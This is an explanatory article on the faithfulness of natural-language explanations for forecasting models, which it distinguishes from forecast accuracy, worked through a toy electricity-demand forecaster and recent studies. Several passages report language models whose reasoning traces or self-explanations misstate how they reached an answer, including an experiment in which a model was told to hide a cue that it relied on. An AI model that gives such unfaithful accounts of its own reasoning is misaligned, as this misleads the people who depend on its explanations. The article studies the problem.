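# Faithfulness of natural-language explanations for black-box forecasting models, judged separately from forecast accuracy

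## Forecasting models and the explanations attached to them

A forecasting model, or forecaster, is a computer program that uses available information to estimate something not yet known, such as next week's electricity demand or the winner of an election. Many forecasters now come with a text in ordinary language that gives reasons for the estimate. The program that writes this text is the explainer, which can be the forecaster itself or a separate program. The text is faithful if it correctly describes how the forecaster reached its forecast, whether or not the forecast comes true.

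People who depend on forecasts have practical reasons to want such explanations. Grid operators, for instance, use forecasts to keep electricity supply and demand in balance at every moment. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that explanations can help users decide when to rely on a forecast and help developers catch a model that has learned a spurious pattern. Transparency rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, add some legal pressure.

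### Forecasts and their scores

A forecast can be a single number or a range, such as a low and a high figure that should bracket the true value nine times in ten. For a yes-or-no event, it is usually a probability.

A toy forecaster predicts a town's weekly electricity demand. It starts from last week's demand and adds 10 if the coming week has a public holiday. Last week's demand was 100 and a holiday is coming, so it forecasts 110. Then the offices close for the holiday and the town uses only 88.

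That 88 is the outcome, and forecast accuracy is how close the forecast came to it. For a single number, the simplest measure is the absolute error, which is the size of the miss regardless of direction. Here it is 22. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors over many forecasts. The root mean squared error squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large misses count for more.

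An error of 22 is hard to judge without a comparison. Researchers often use a persistence baseline, which repeats an earlier value. Repeating last week's 100 would have missed by 12, so the toy forecaster's holiday adjustment made its forecast worse that week. On real load data from a German grid operator, Hertel and colleagues found a root mean squared error of 652 megawatts for a baseline that repeats the value from one week earlier, and 263 for a Transformer, a type of neural network.

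Probabilities need another kind of score, because a single outcome can't show that "70%" was wrong. The usual choice is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the probability, and square the result. Over N forecasts the score is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where p is the probability and y the outcome. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 2026 US Senate race in Iowa makes a handy example. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the forecasting company's own panel gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance, while prices on the betting market Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won. The panel's score on that race is (0.52 − 1)², or about 0.23, and the market's is (0.43 − 1)², or about 0.32. Lower is better, so the panel did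 better, though only slightly better than a coin flip would have.

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. When Good Judgment published its comparison, Alaska was still too close to call, so the company reported two average scores for the same 16 forecasts by its panel, 0.086 if one candidate won there and 0.108 if the other did. The forecasts and the reasoning behind them were already fixed, so the two averages differed only because of the possible outcomes in Alaska.

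### What makes a forecaster a black box

Anyone can read the toy forecaster's rule, but a black box is a model whose workings its users cannot read, either because the owner hides them or because they are too complex to follow. Hertel and colleagues give the usual explanation for this complexity, which is that modern forecasters have many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and no single parameter corresponds to anything like "add 10 for a holiday."

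Opaque models are not always more accurate. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared four models for forecasting one French household's weekly electricity use. The easiest to interpret was SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients an expert can read directly. Its mean absolute error was 20.12 kilowatt-hours, against 20.55 for XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees. XGBoost had a lower squared error than SARIMAX, so it made fewer large mistakes. A small neural network did far worse, with a mean absolute error of 33.29. The data covered only about 200 weeks, which gives a complex model little to learn from.

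A black box may still be open to experiment. Someone who can run the toy forecaster but not read it could switch the holiday off, see the forecast drop from 110 to 100, and learn most of the rule. Someone with only a record of past forecasts can't do that. Explainers differ in the same way, so it matters a great deal what input each one receives.

### A separate explainer for a numerical forecaster

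In one common arrangement, a numerical model produces the forecast and a language model then writes an explanation of it. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it comes after the forecast, from a model that did not help produce it.

An explainer may have access only to the history of the series and the forecast, like the one Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built in *XForecast*. Their software splits the history into segments wherever the slope changes, then computes each segment's trend, seasonality, mean and standard deviation. A language model uses those statistics to write an analysis of the whole series. It then receives the history, the forecast and its own analysis, and writes a short report. The researchers used this procedure on five forecasters, from classical statistical methods to large neural networks.

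One of the resulting reports presents the forecast as a sign that a volatile series "may be reaching an equilibrium point." That is a reasonable description of the curve, but it doesn't explain how the forecaster computed the curve, and the explainer had no evidence about that.

The toy forecaster shows how serious the gap is. Suppose the explainer receives 100 and 110. A rule that adds 10 for a holiday and a rule that adds 10% every week would both produce those numbers, so the explainer's input is the same in either case. It might write about a holiday or about steady growth, but it would pick the right one only through luck or a good prior guess.

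Other explainers also receive feature attributions, which are numbers that divide credit for a forecast among its inputs. SHAP and LIME are the two best-known methods for computing them. The household forecasters that Lukassen and colleagues studied resemble the toy forecaster. Apart from SARIMAX, each predicts the next week's use from the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Lukassen and colleagues give a typical SHAP output for such a model as +0.23 for last week's consumption, −0.15 for the week of the year and +0.08 for the holiday count. For the toy forecaster, an attribution measured against an ordinary week with the same starting demand would credit the holiday with the full +10. An explainer given that number would have reason to mention the holiday rather than steady growth.

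Explainers are usually given more than the forecast and its attributions. In the follow-up *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave the explainer the forecast, the raw inputs, the SHAP values in order of size, the forecaster's error metrics and some background on the domain. The explainer therefore had evidence about how accurate the forecaster had been on past data, as well as about which inputs had moved this forecast.

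In *From XAI to Stories*, attributions made surprisingly little difference to the ratings of the finished text. Two language models scored 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. Excluding SARIMAX, explanations averaged 4.28 with SHAP, 4.28 with LIME and 4.24 with no attributions. Only the score for usefulness to experts changed noticeably, from 3.78 without attributions to about 3.95 with them. An explainer with no information about what drove the forecast can evidently write an explanation that reads almost as well.

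*Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) describes explanations that may also use retrieved sources such as news reports, and sets the standard that every claim should have verifiable support in the data or those sources. This helps prevent invented claims, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecaster used the same material. A news story about a factory adding a night shift would be a sound reason to expect higher demand in the town, but the toy forecaster's rule doesn't take news as an input.

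### A language model that forecasts and explains itself

Language models can also make the forecast, mostly for questions about events, where the evidence is text. The same model then produces both the forecast and the explanation.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies one such model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Its developers further trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, to forecast, using rewards for answers that automatic checks could confirm. Each prompt contains a question and retrieved news articles. The model first writes text called a reasoning trace, then gives a short answer.

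A reasoning trace is one kind of self-explanation. Another is a post-hoc explanation, which the model gives when a user asks for its reasons after it has answered. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so only text that comes before the answer can affect it.

In principle, this explainer has the best access of all because it is also the forecaster. The evidence, the text so far and the network's internal activity all feed into the words it produces. But the text may still leave out information that the network holds. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether each forecast would prove correct. The probes' estimates matched the real success rate much better than the confidence the model stated in words, so the network held some information about its chances of being right that its stated confidence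 didn't convey.

Many of the leading systems are no longer single models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for current information and has an ensemble of models make forecasts. Another language model then analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast. If that last model writes an explanation, it works from what the other models wrote, much as an outside explainer would, so calling the result a self-explanation is not quite accurate.

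### Reasoning that feeds a numerical forecaster

In a newer arrangement, the reasoning comes before the forecast. A language model reads the history of a series and text about an upcoming event, then writes out its reasoning. A numerical model takes that reasoning as input and makes the forecast. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement.

Here the explainer writes its text before any forecast exists. For the town, it might write that offices will close for the holiday and that demand should dip for a week. The numerical model would then use this text along with the recent history and, if the text influences it as intended, forecast a value below 100. A reader can't tell from the text how much weight the numerical model gives it.

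### How good the forecasters are in late 2026

Much of the recent progress in forecasting numerical series has come from time-series foundation models, which are neural networks that train on thousands of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares several of them with a seasonal baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier. On short-range forecasts from GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, the error of Google's TimesFM 3.0 was 51% to 70% of the baseline's, depending on the group of series. *t0* (2026) ranks TimesFM 3.0 first on GIFT-Eval among released models that work without extra training, and reports that traditional statistical systems consistently do worse.

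*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), however, cites benchmarks in which zero-shot foundation models are competitive with carefully tuned, task-specific models but don't beat them, and lose to statistical methods on irregular series. A utility with years of its own data may still do best with a model built for its specific task.

AI systems now forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared people and AI more directly, with ten professionals competing against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026),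 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin easily explained by chance, whereas they had won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

The parity covers standard questions, such as "will this happen by that date?" There is less evidence of parity on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. About a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts who spoke to Alexander for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions and were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

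## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Much of the research on explanations takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process language. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, whereas its plausibility is how convincing people find it.

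An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse. Attributing the toy forecaster's prediction of 110 to the 10 it adds for a holiday is faithful, but a grid operator who knows that offices will close would expect demand to fall and might find the explanation absurd. The operator would probably find an explanation about a cold spell and electric heaters more convincing, but it would be unfaithful because the forecaster has no temperature input. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about convincing but unfaithful explanations. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation gives the model's real basis for it.

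The operator disagrees with the forecaster's rule, which the explanation describes correctly. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate whether a model's predictions match events from whether an explanation matches the model. They add that even both together wouldn't show that the model works the way the world does. A faithful explanation of the toy forecaster is evidence only about the forecaster, so it doesn't show that holidays raise the town's demand.

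### What counts as a model's reasoning

The definition depends on the phrase "reasoning process," which is hard to define for a machine. Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). For a forecaster, the phrase could refer to how the output depends on the input in general, which inputs caused a particular forecast, or the model's internal computation.

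Suppose a second forecaster works like the toy one but uses a flag for bank closures instead of the flag for public holidays. The two flags always match in the town's records, so the two forecasters have always produced the same numbers. The explanation "the forecast is 10 higher because the holiday flag is on" fits the past behavior of both, since both run 10 higher in weeks when that flag is on. But its causal claim is true only of the original, because the second forecaster never receives the holiday flag. The forecasts would differ in a week with a bank strike but no public holiday. If the previous week's figure was 100, the original would forecast 100 and the second forecaster 110.

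What a forecaster responds to in general can also differ from what caused a particular forecast. A holiday in any week of the year would change the toy forecaster's output, but in a week without one, no holiday raised the forecast.

The toy forecaster's computation could be changed without changing its output for any input or how much each input matters. For example, it could calculate both 100 and 110 and then use the holiday flag to choose between them. The explanation "it checked for a holiday and then added 10" would then be wrong, even though it correctly describes the original's steps. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that two processes can give their inputs similar weight while performing completely different operations.

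Researchers define faithfulness in different ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a behavioral standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up requires accurate information about causes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires more for what it calls explanatory faithfulness: each step of the explanation must match the network's internal activity at the corresponding stage.

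Whether an explanation is faithful to a model's computation can depend on how finely the computation is described. Researchers have disagreed, for example, about small networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that structurally similar networks learned different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, but the "Clock" adds their angles and the "Pizza" adds their positions. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analyzed whole groups of neurons in the networks from that study. The groups arranged the inputs in the same disc in both kinds of network, and the researchers concluded that both run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had also found a shared abstract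 algorithm, along with low-level differences. An explanation of that abstract algorithm could therefore be faithful to both networks, while an explanation of individual neurons might fit only one.

Most explanations attached to forecasts name a few inputs and the direction in which each one pushed the forecast, which is a claim about causes. A language model's explanation that reads "I started from the base rate and then adjusted for the news" is a claim about steps, and only evidence about the model's computation can support it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) states that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so nobody can assess it without first establishing what the explanation claims.

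### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions. They describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and simple forecasters violate all three.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. The bank-closure forecaster is a counterexample to the assumption in every recorded week, and the version that computes both figures is one on all inputs. An explainer that named the holiday flag for one forecaster and the bank flag for the other would fail this test even though both explanations were correct. With language models, it is hard even to establish that two sets of predictions are the same. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues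 (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that one model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose an engineer gives the toy forecaster a safeguard against faulty meters. If last week's figure is above 105, the program discards it and uses the average of the four weeks before. Say that average is 105 and no holiday is coming. After a reading of 104 the forecast is 104, and after a reading of 106 it is 105. The inputs and forecasts barely differ, but the program repeats last week's figure in the first case and discards it in the second, so a faithful explainer should describe the two forecasts differently. Such thresholds are common because decision trees consist of them. With language models, inputs that look similar to a person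 may also not be similar for the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma from a prompt can change the answer.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A forecaster that adds 10 only if a holiday falls on a weekday violates this assumption. In a week with a holiday on Tuesday, removing the holiday lowers the forecast by 10, and so does moving it to Sunday. If each fact is credited with the drop that follows when it no longer holds, the credits total 20, although the forecast rose by only 10, because the increase depends on both facts together. A language model may hardly use the input at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predict whether a text is positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a sentiment, apparently by relying on what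 they learned in training.

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to prove explanations unfaithful, since one bad case is enough for that. But the counterexamples show that an explanation may fail such a test because the assumption is wrong.

### Properties that resemble faithfulness

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, and also with agreement between the explanation and the forecast. The explanation "A cold spell usually adds about 10 to last week's 100, so expect 110" matches the toy forecaster's number exactly but misdescribes how the forecaster produced it.

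*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines faithfulness precisely for a model that receives a problem, writes an intermediate step and then writes a solution. In stepwise reasoning, the solution depends only on the written step. In skip-step reasoning, the model ignores that step and computes the solution directly from the problem. If the step and the solution are both correct, the text looks the same in either case, and the only way to tell which kind of reasoning took place is to alter the step. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, similarly objected that the tests then in use checked whether a model's outputs were consistent with one another, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

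An explanation can be true without being complete. "The forecast starts from last week's demand of 100" is true of the toy forecaster but leaves out the holiday. An explanation that listed last week's demand, the holiday, the temperature and the price of electricity would leave nothing out, but the forecaster doesn't use the last two. United States rules on credit denials, which Shanklin and colleagues use as a case study, treat these as separate faults. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must "relate only to those factors actually scored," and it may not omit any principal reason. Still, an omission can make a true statement misleading. If the operator asks why the forecast is higher than last week's demand, "last week's demand was 100" doesn't answer the question, and offering it as an answer implies that nothing else mattered.

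Simulatability is how well an observer given the explanation can predict the forecaster's output, and it differs from faithfulness. Someone who believes that the toy forecaster adds 10 when the banks close will predict its output perfectly in every recorded week but be wrong about which input it uses. The explanation "the holiday flag raised this forecast" is true, but it gives no amount, so it is little help in predicting the forecast for the next holiday week.

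Because Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness through prediction, their results show how much this difference could matter. They measured the share of an observer's mistakes that an explanation removed. Self-explanations from GPT-5 models removed 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answers. Across five families, the advantage of self-explanation ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The outside models couldn't see how the original model had reached its answer, so most of the help came from something other than inside knowledge. They may have guessed the right criteria or named factors that merely go along with them, as bank closures go along with holidays.

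An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate dimension of quality. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, an explainer for the town's forecaster could attribute the forecast to the weather in the kinds of week the forecaster usually gets right and to sunspots in the rest.

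The reverse can happen too, and Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up calls the result a Trojan explanation. Some text classifiers have one component that highlights words and another that sees only those words and makes the decision. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the deciding component received nothing else. But the highlighter could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions of the highlights, regardless of what the highlighted words meant. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to predict one classifier's decisions on movie reviews from the positions alone, and it was right 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifier used such a code, but the design didn't prevent it.

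### Degrees and scope

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn." An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it will differ from the model on some inputs. A long enough search will find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks or regions of the input.

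Suppose the toy forecaster can't output more than 150, the most the town's supply line can carry. The explanation "It adds 10 for a holiday" is exactly right for this week's forecast of 110 and for nearby inputs, such as a previous week of 95 or 120. But after a week at 145, the forecaster adds only 5. The explanation is therefore faithful for this forecast and nearby inputs but not for all inputs, and a reader planning for a record-breaking winter needs to know that. An explanation can also be partly wrong within its scope. "It adds about 12 for a holiday" gives the right cause and direction but a slightly wrong amount, so it is far better than the story about the cold spell.

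There is no universal scale for comparing how faithful explanations are. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues that the right measure depends on the situation, because safety may require perfect faithfulness for some inputs and much less for others. Shanklin and colleagues attribute differences between measures to what the explanation claims, which changed inputs the evaluator tries, and how the evaluator combines the results. They prove that these choices can reverse a ranking.

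Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two measures of faithfulness, and they can conflict. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the evaluator removes the inputs that the explanation names. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when the evaluator keeps only those inputs, so a smaller fall is better. Suppose a forecaster adds 10 if either the holiday flag or the bank-closure flag is on, and another 4 if the weather will be cold. All three conditions hold this week, so it adds 14. One explanation names the holiday and another names the cold. The cold explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the cold lowers the output by 4, while removing the holiday changes nothing as long as the bank-closure flag is on. But the holiday explanation scores better on sufficiency, since the output falls by only 4 when the holiday is kept alone, compared with 10 for the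 cold.

| Input named | Increase left if only this input is kept | Increase left if this input is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday flag | 10 | 14 |
| Cold weather | 4 | 10 |

The holiday explanation scores better on sufficiency because the holiday alone would have produced most of the increase. It scores worse on comprehensiveness because the bank flag would have produced the same 10 without the holiday. Both results are correct, since the holiday was enough for most of the increase and part of the increase needed the cold. "The holiday explains the increase" is too vague to score until someone specifies whether it means the holiday was sufficient or necessary.

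### Whether a network has reasons to report

A more basic objection might be that a network has no reasons. A human forecaster may expect higher demand because she believes that holidays bring visitors, but a network multiplies and adds numbers, so a text about its reasons might seem to have no factual basis. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a related doubt about self-explanations, arguing that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process.

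Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up offers a reply by separating the causes of a decision from the intentions that people read into it. If a translation system always gives the word "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. The system has no explicit beliefs, but the claim that a given input word led to the masculine form is still true or false. Likewise, the toy forecaster has no opinion about holidays, but switching off the holiday flag lowers its forecast from 110 to 100, so "the holiday raised the forecast" is true and "the cold raised the forecast" is false. Lack of access makes a self-explanation less likely to be right, but the explanation is still either right or wrong. Mayne and colleagues also found a small advantage for self-explanations, which suggests that models have some access.

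The reply is weaker for claims about internal steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation of a given type. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested two different algorithms for XOR by altering the network's internal states and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several different places in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its behavior, but if so, a standard test failed to identify it in a network with six hidden neurons. A language model's account of its own steps may therefore have several incompatible rivals that fit the evidence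 equally well. Claims about inputs are easier to test, because anyone who can rerun the forecaster can switch off the holiday flag and see how the forecast changes.

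## Why a poor forecast can have a correct explanation

The toy forecaster predicted a demand of 110 for the holiday week, and the town used 88. "It started at 100 and added 10 for the holiday" is still a correct explanation of the forecast. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a forecast makes claims about how the forecaster produced it.
2. The forecaster finished producing the forecast before the outcome occurred.
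3. So the outcome cannot make those claims true or false.

The miss of 22 shows only that the forecaster's method worked badly that week, not that anyone misdescribed the method. This conclusion can feel wrong because people tend to judge a decision by its outcome, a habit known as outcome bias. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise write that researchers should be able to "interpret incorrect model predictions, just the same as correct ones."

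### Two functions with different inputs

Write the forecaster as f, its input as x, the outcome as y and the explanation as e. The forecast is then f(x), and the two measures are functions of different things:

Forecast accuracy = A(f(x), y)

Faithfulness = F(f, x, e)

Measuring a forecast's accuracy requires only the number the forecaster produced and the outcome. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the forecaster produced that number, regardless of the outcome.

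Some explanations are precise enough to predict the model's output. For these, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness by the gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's. "Last week's demand plus 10 for a holiday" predicts 110 and the forecaster produced 110, so the gap is 0, whatever the town actually used. This test is lenient, since the explanation about a cold spell could give the same number. A stricter test would examine the forecaster more closely, but it still wouldn't need the outcome. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) likewise compares explanations of single predictions with the predictive model.

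The second premise needs some care, because most forecasters learn from outcomes. Suppose the engineers chose 10 by averaging the rise in demand over past holiday weeks. Those past outcomes are part of the reason the forecaster adds 10, and an explanation could correctly mention them, but they were known before this forecast. The new outcome of 88 can affect the rule only if the engineers retrain the forecaster, and an explanation of the forecast of 110 would still have to describe the old version. Anyone who wants to check explanations later should therefore keep a copy of the version that made the forecast.

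In a backtest, researchers ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened, so the outcome can influence the forecast. For example, a language model's training data may include the result of an election. If the model draws on that result but explains its answer by citing polls, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits something that helped produce the answer. Whether the answer was correct still has no bearing on whether the explanation is faithful.

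### The four combinations

In a second week, the forecast is good. It is December, demand was 120 the week before, and a holiday is coming, so the toy forecaster predicts 130. The town uses 129. The holiday made no difference to demand, and the whole rise came from people running electric heaters during a cold spell.

| Explanation | Forecast 110, outcome 88 | Forecast 130, outcome 129 |
|---|---|---|
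| "It started from last week's demand and added 10 for the holiday" | Faithful, inaccurate forecast | Faithful, accurate forecast |
| "Cold weather will raise demand" | Unfaithful, inaccurate forecast | Unfaithful, accurate forecast |

The cold-weather explanation fits both forecasts, because each is higher than the previous week's demand. But it is unfaithful in both weeks, because the forecaster has no weather input.

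The December version is the hardest to detect because the forecast was nearly perfect and the explanation gives the real cause of the rise. A grid operator who checked it against events would find nothing wrong. Suppose demand then stands at 120, another cold spell is on its way and there is no holiday. An operator who believed the explanation would expect the forecaster to allow for the cold, but it would repeat 120. With the faithful explanation, the operator would have known that December's success was luck.

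Language models produce all four combinations of correct or incorrect answers with faithful or unfaithful explanations. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. Two experts labeled each trace as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
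| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Nearly half of the wrong answers had a faithful trace, and nearly a quarter of the correct answers had an unfaithful one. These counts are approximate at best, because the experts couldn't observe how the models had reached their answers and relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps. The experts agreed closely with each other, but they could still have been wrong about the models.

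### Explanations that mix the model with the world

The first premise is too simple for many real explanations, which also make claims about the world. An explanation of the toy forecaster's 110 might read, "Demand will rise because the holiday brings visitors, which adds about 10, and the forecaster is rarely off by more than 5." The outcome makes part of that sentence false. To score the explanation, an evaluator has to separate its claims and identify what evidence would settle each one.

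| Claim | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will rise | The outcome | False, since demand fell to 88 |
| The holiday brings visitors | Visitor counts | True or false regardless of the forecaster |
| The holiday raised the forecast | A run with the holiday switched off | True |
| The increase was about 10 | The same run | True |
| The forecaster took visitors into account | Its list of inputs | False |
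| It is rarely off by more than 5 | Its record in earlier weeks | Depends on that record |

Only the third, fourth and fifth claims count toward faithfulness. The last claim describes how well the forecaster performs, not how it produced this number.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "because", which can introduce a cause of the demand or a cause of the forecast. Researchers have a related dispute over whether feature attributions should be true to the model or true to the data. If someone asks why the forecaster predicted a rise and the explanation mentions visitors, they will naturally assume that visitors somehow entered the calculation. Read that way, the explanation is partly unfaithful. An explainer can avoid the problem by writing, "The forecaster added 10 because its holiday flag was on. It has no data on visitors."

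Separating claims about the world from claims about the model's reasoning is harder when a language model makes the forecast, because a claim about the world can also be a step in its reasoning. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance and explains that it relied on a poll showing her two points ahead. The news article it read had misprinted the poll, which actually showed her two points behind. The claim about the poll is false, but if the model's answer depended on the misprinted figure, the explanation is faithful. It would also be faithful if the model had invented the poll in its reasoning trace and then relied on it.

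Shen and colleagues have some evidence that looking for errors is a poor way to find unfaithfulness. They had language models try to detect unfaithful traces either by checking each step for mistakes or by judging the faithfulness of the whole trace. Judging the whole trace agreed better with the experts' labels in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. However, the models also judged more text at a time with this method, which may explain part of the difference.

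### When accuracy and faithfulness are correlated

Shen and colleagues found unfaithful traces in 52% of wrong answers, compared with 23% of correct ones. Someone who accepts that a single poor forecast can have a faithful explanation might still take this pattern across many answers as a sign that accuracy is at least part of what makes an explanation faithful.

A correlation between accuracy and faithfulness doesn't make accuracy part of the definition of faithfulness, any more than the correlation between height and weight makes height part of the definition of weight. Accuracy and faithfulness both depend on the forecaster and its input, so anything about these that affects both will produce a correlation. Difficulty is a likely cause. Shen and colleagues found unfaithful traces for about 18% of easy logic questions and 38% of hard ones, and models also get more of the hard questions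 wrong. The labeling may also contribute, because an expert who notices a wrong answer may look harder for flaws in the trace.

A more accurate model can also produce unfaithful traces more often. On a set of algebra problems in the same study, Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.6% correctly and LLaMA3.1-8B answered 75.3%, but 26% of Qwen's traces were unfaithful, compared with 22% of LLaMA's.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness without human judges. For each step of a reasoning trace, a language model identified which earlier steps logically support it. The researchers then used the tested model's word probabilities to estimate how much the step depended on other earlier steps, and counted that dependence as unfaithful. To check the measure, they told a model that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithful share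 for the final answer rose on all three datasets, for example from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems.

Faithfulness was only weakly and inconsistently linked to correctness. For the largest model tested, wrong answers scored as slightly more faithful than correct ones on two mathematics datasets, and as less faithful on a set of multi-step factual questions. The link with uncertainty was much stronger. The less sure the model was of its final answer, the less faithful that answer tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.80.

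The difference in faithfulness between explanations of correct and incorrect decisions also depends on the explainer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two database records refer to the same thing. Claude-4.6's self-explanations were much more faithful when its decision was correct, by about 0.47 on the study's scale. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced this gap to 0.09. The gap was never more than 0.05 for self-explanations from ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1, and it was close to zero for post-hoc explanation methods. A few examples in a prompt could hardly remove most of the gap if faithfulness included accuracy by definition.

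Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness and accuracy moved in opposite directions. They asked models to rate their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. For high-confidence answers, 57% were correct, and the self-explanation improved an observer's predictions of the model's behavior by 11.9 percentage points. For low-confidence answers, 68% were correct, but the improvement was only 4.5 points. Models rarely chose "low," so the low-confidence group is small and may be unusual.

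In the same study, some of Qwen 3 32B's predictions were worse than guessing. It was right 34% of the time about whether employees would leave their jobs and 32% of the time about whether patients' breast cancer would return. Across all seven datasets, observers who saw its explanations still made over a third fewer mistakes in predicting its answers.

A user who can't test an explanation directly can reasonably treat forecast accuracy as weak evidence of faithfulness only if someone has measured how the two correlate for a similar forecaster and explainer. Measuring that correlation requires a separate score for faithfulness.

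### What use is a faithful account of a bad forecaster?

A correct description of how a model forecasts can matter more than its accuracy score, as a medical case from the 1990s shows. A grid operator might disagree, because an operator with a bad forecaster needs a better one and has little use for a correct description of the bad one.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

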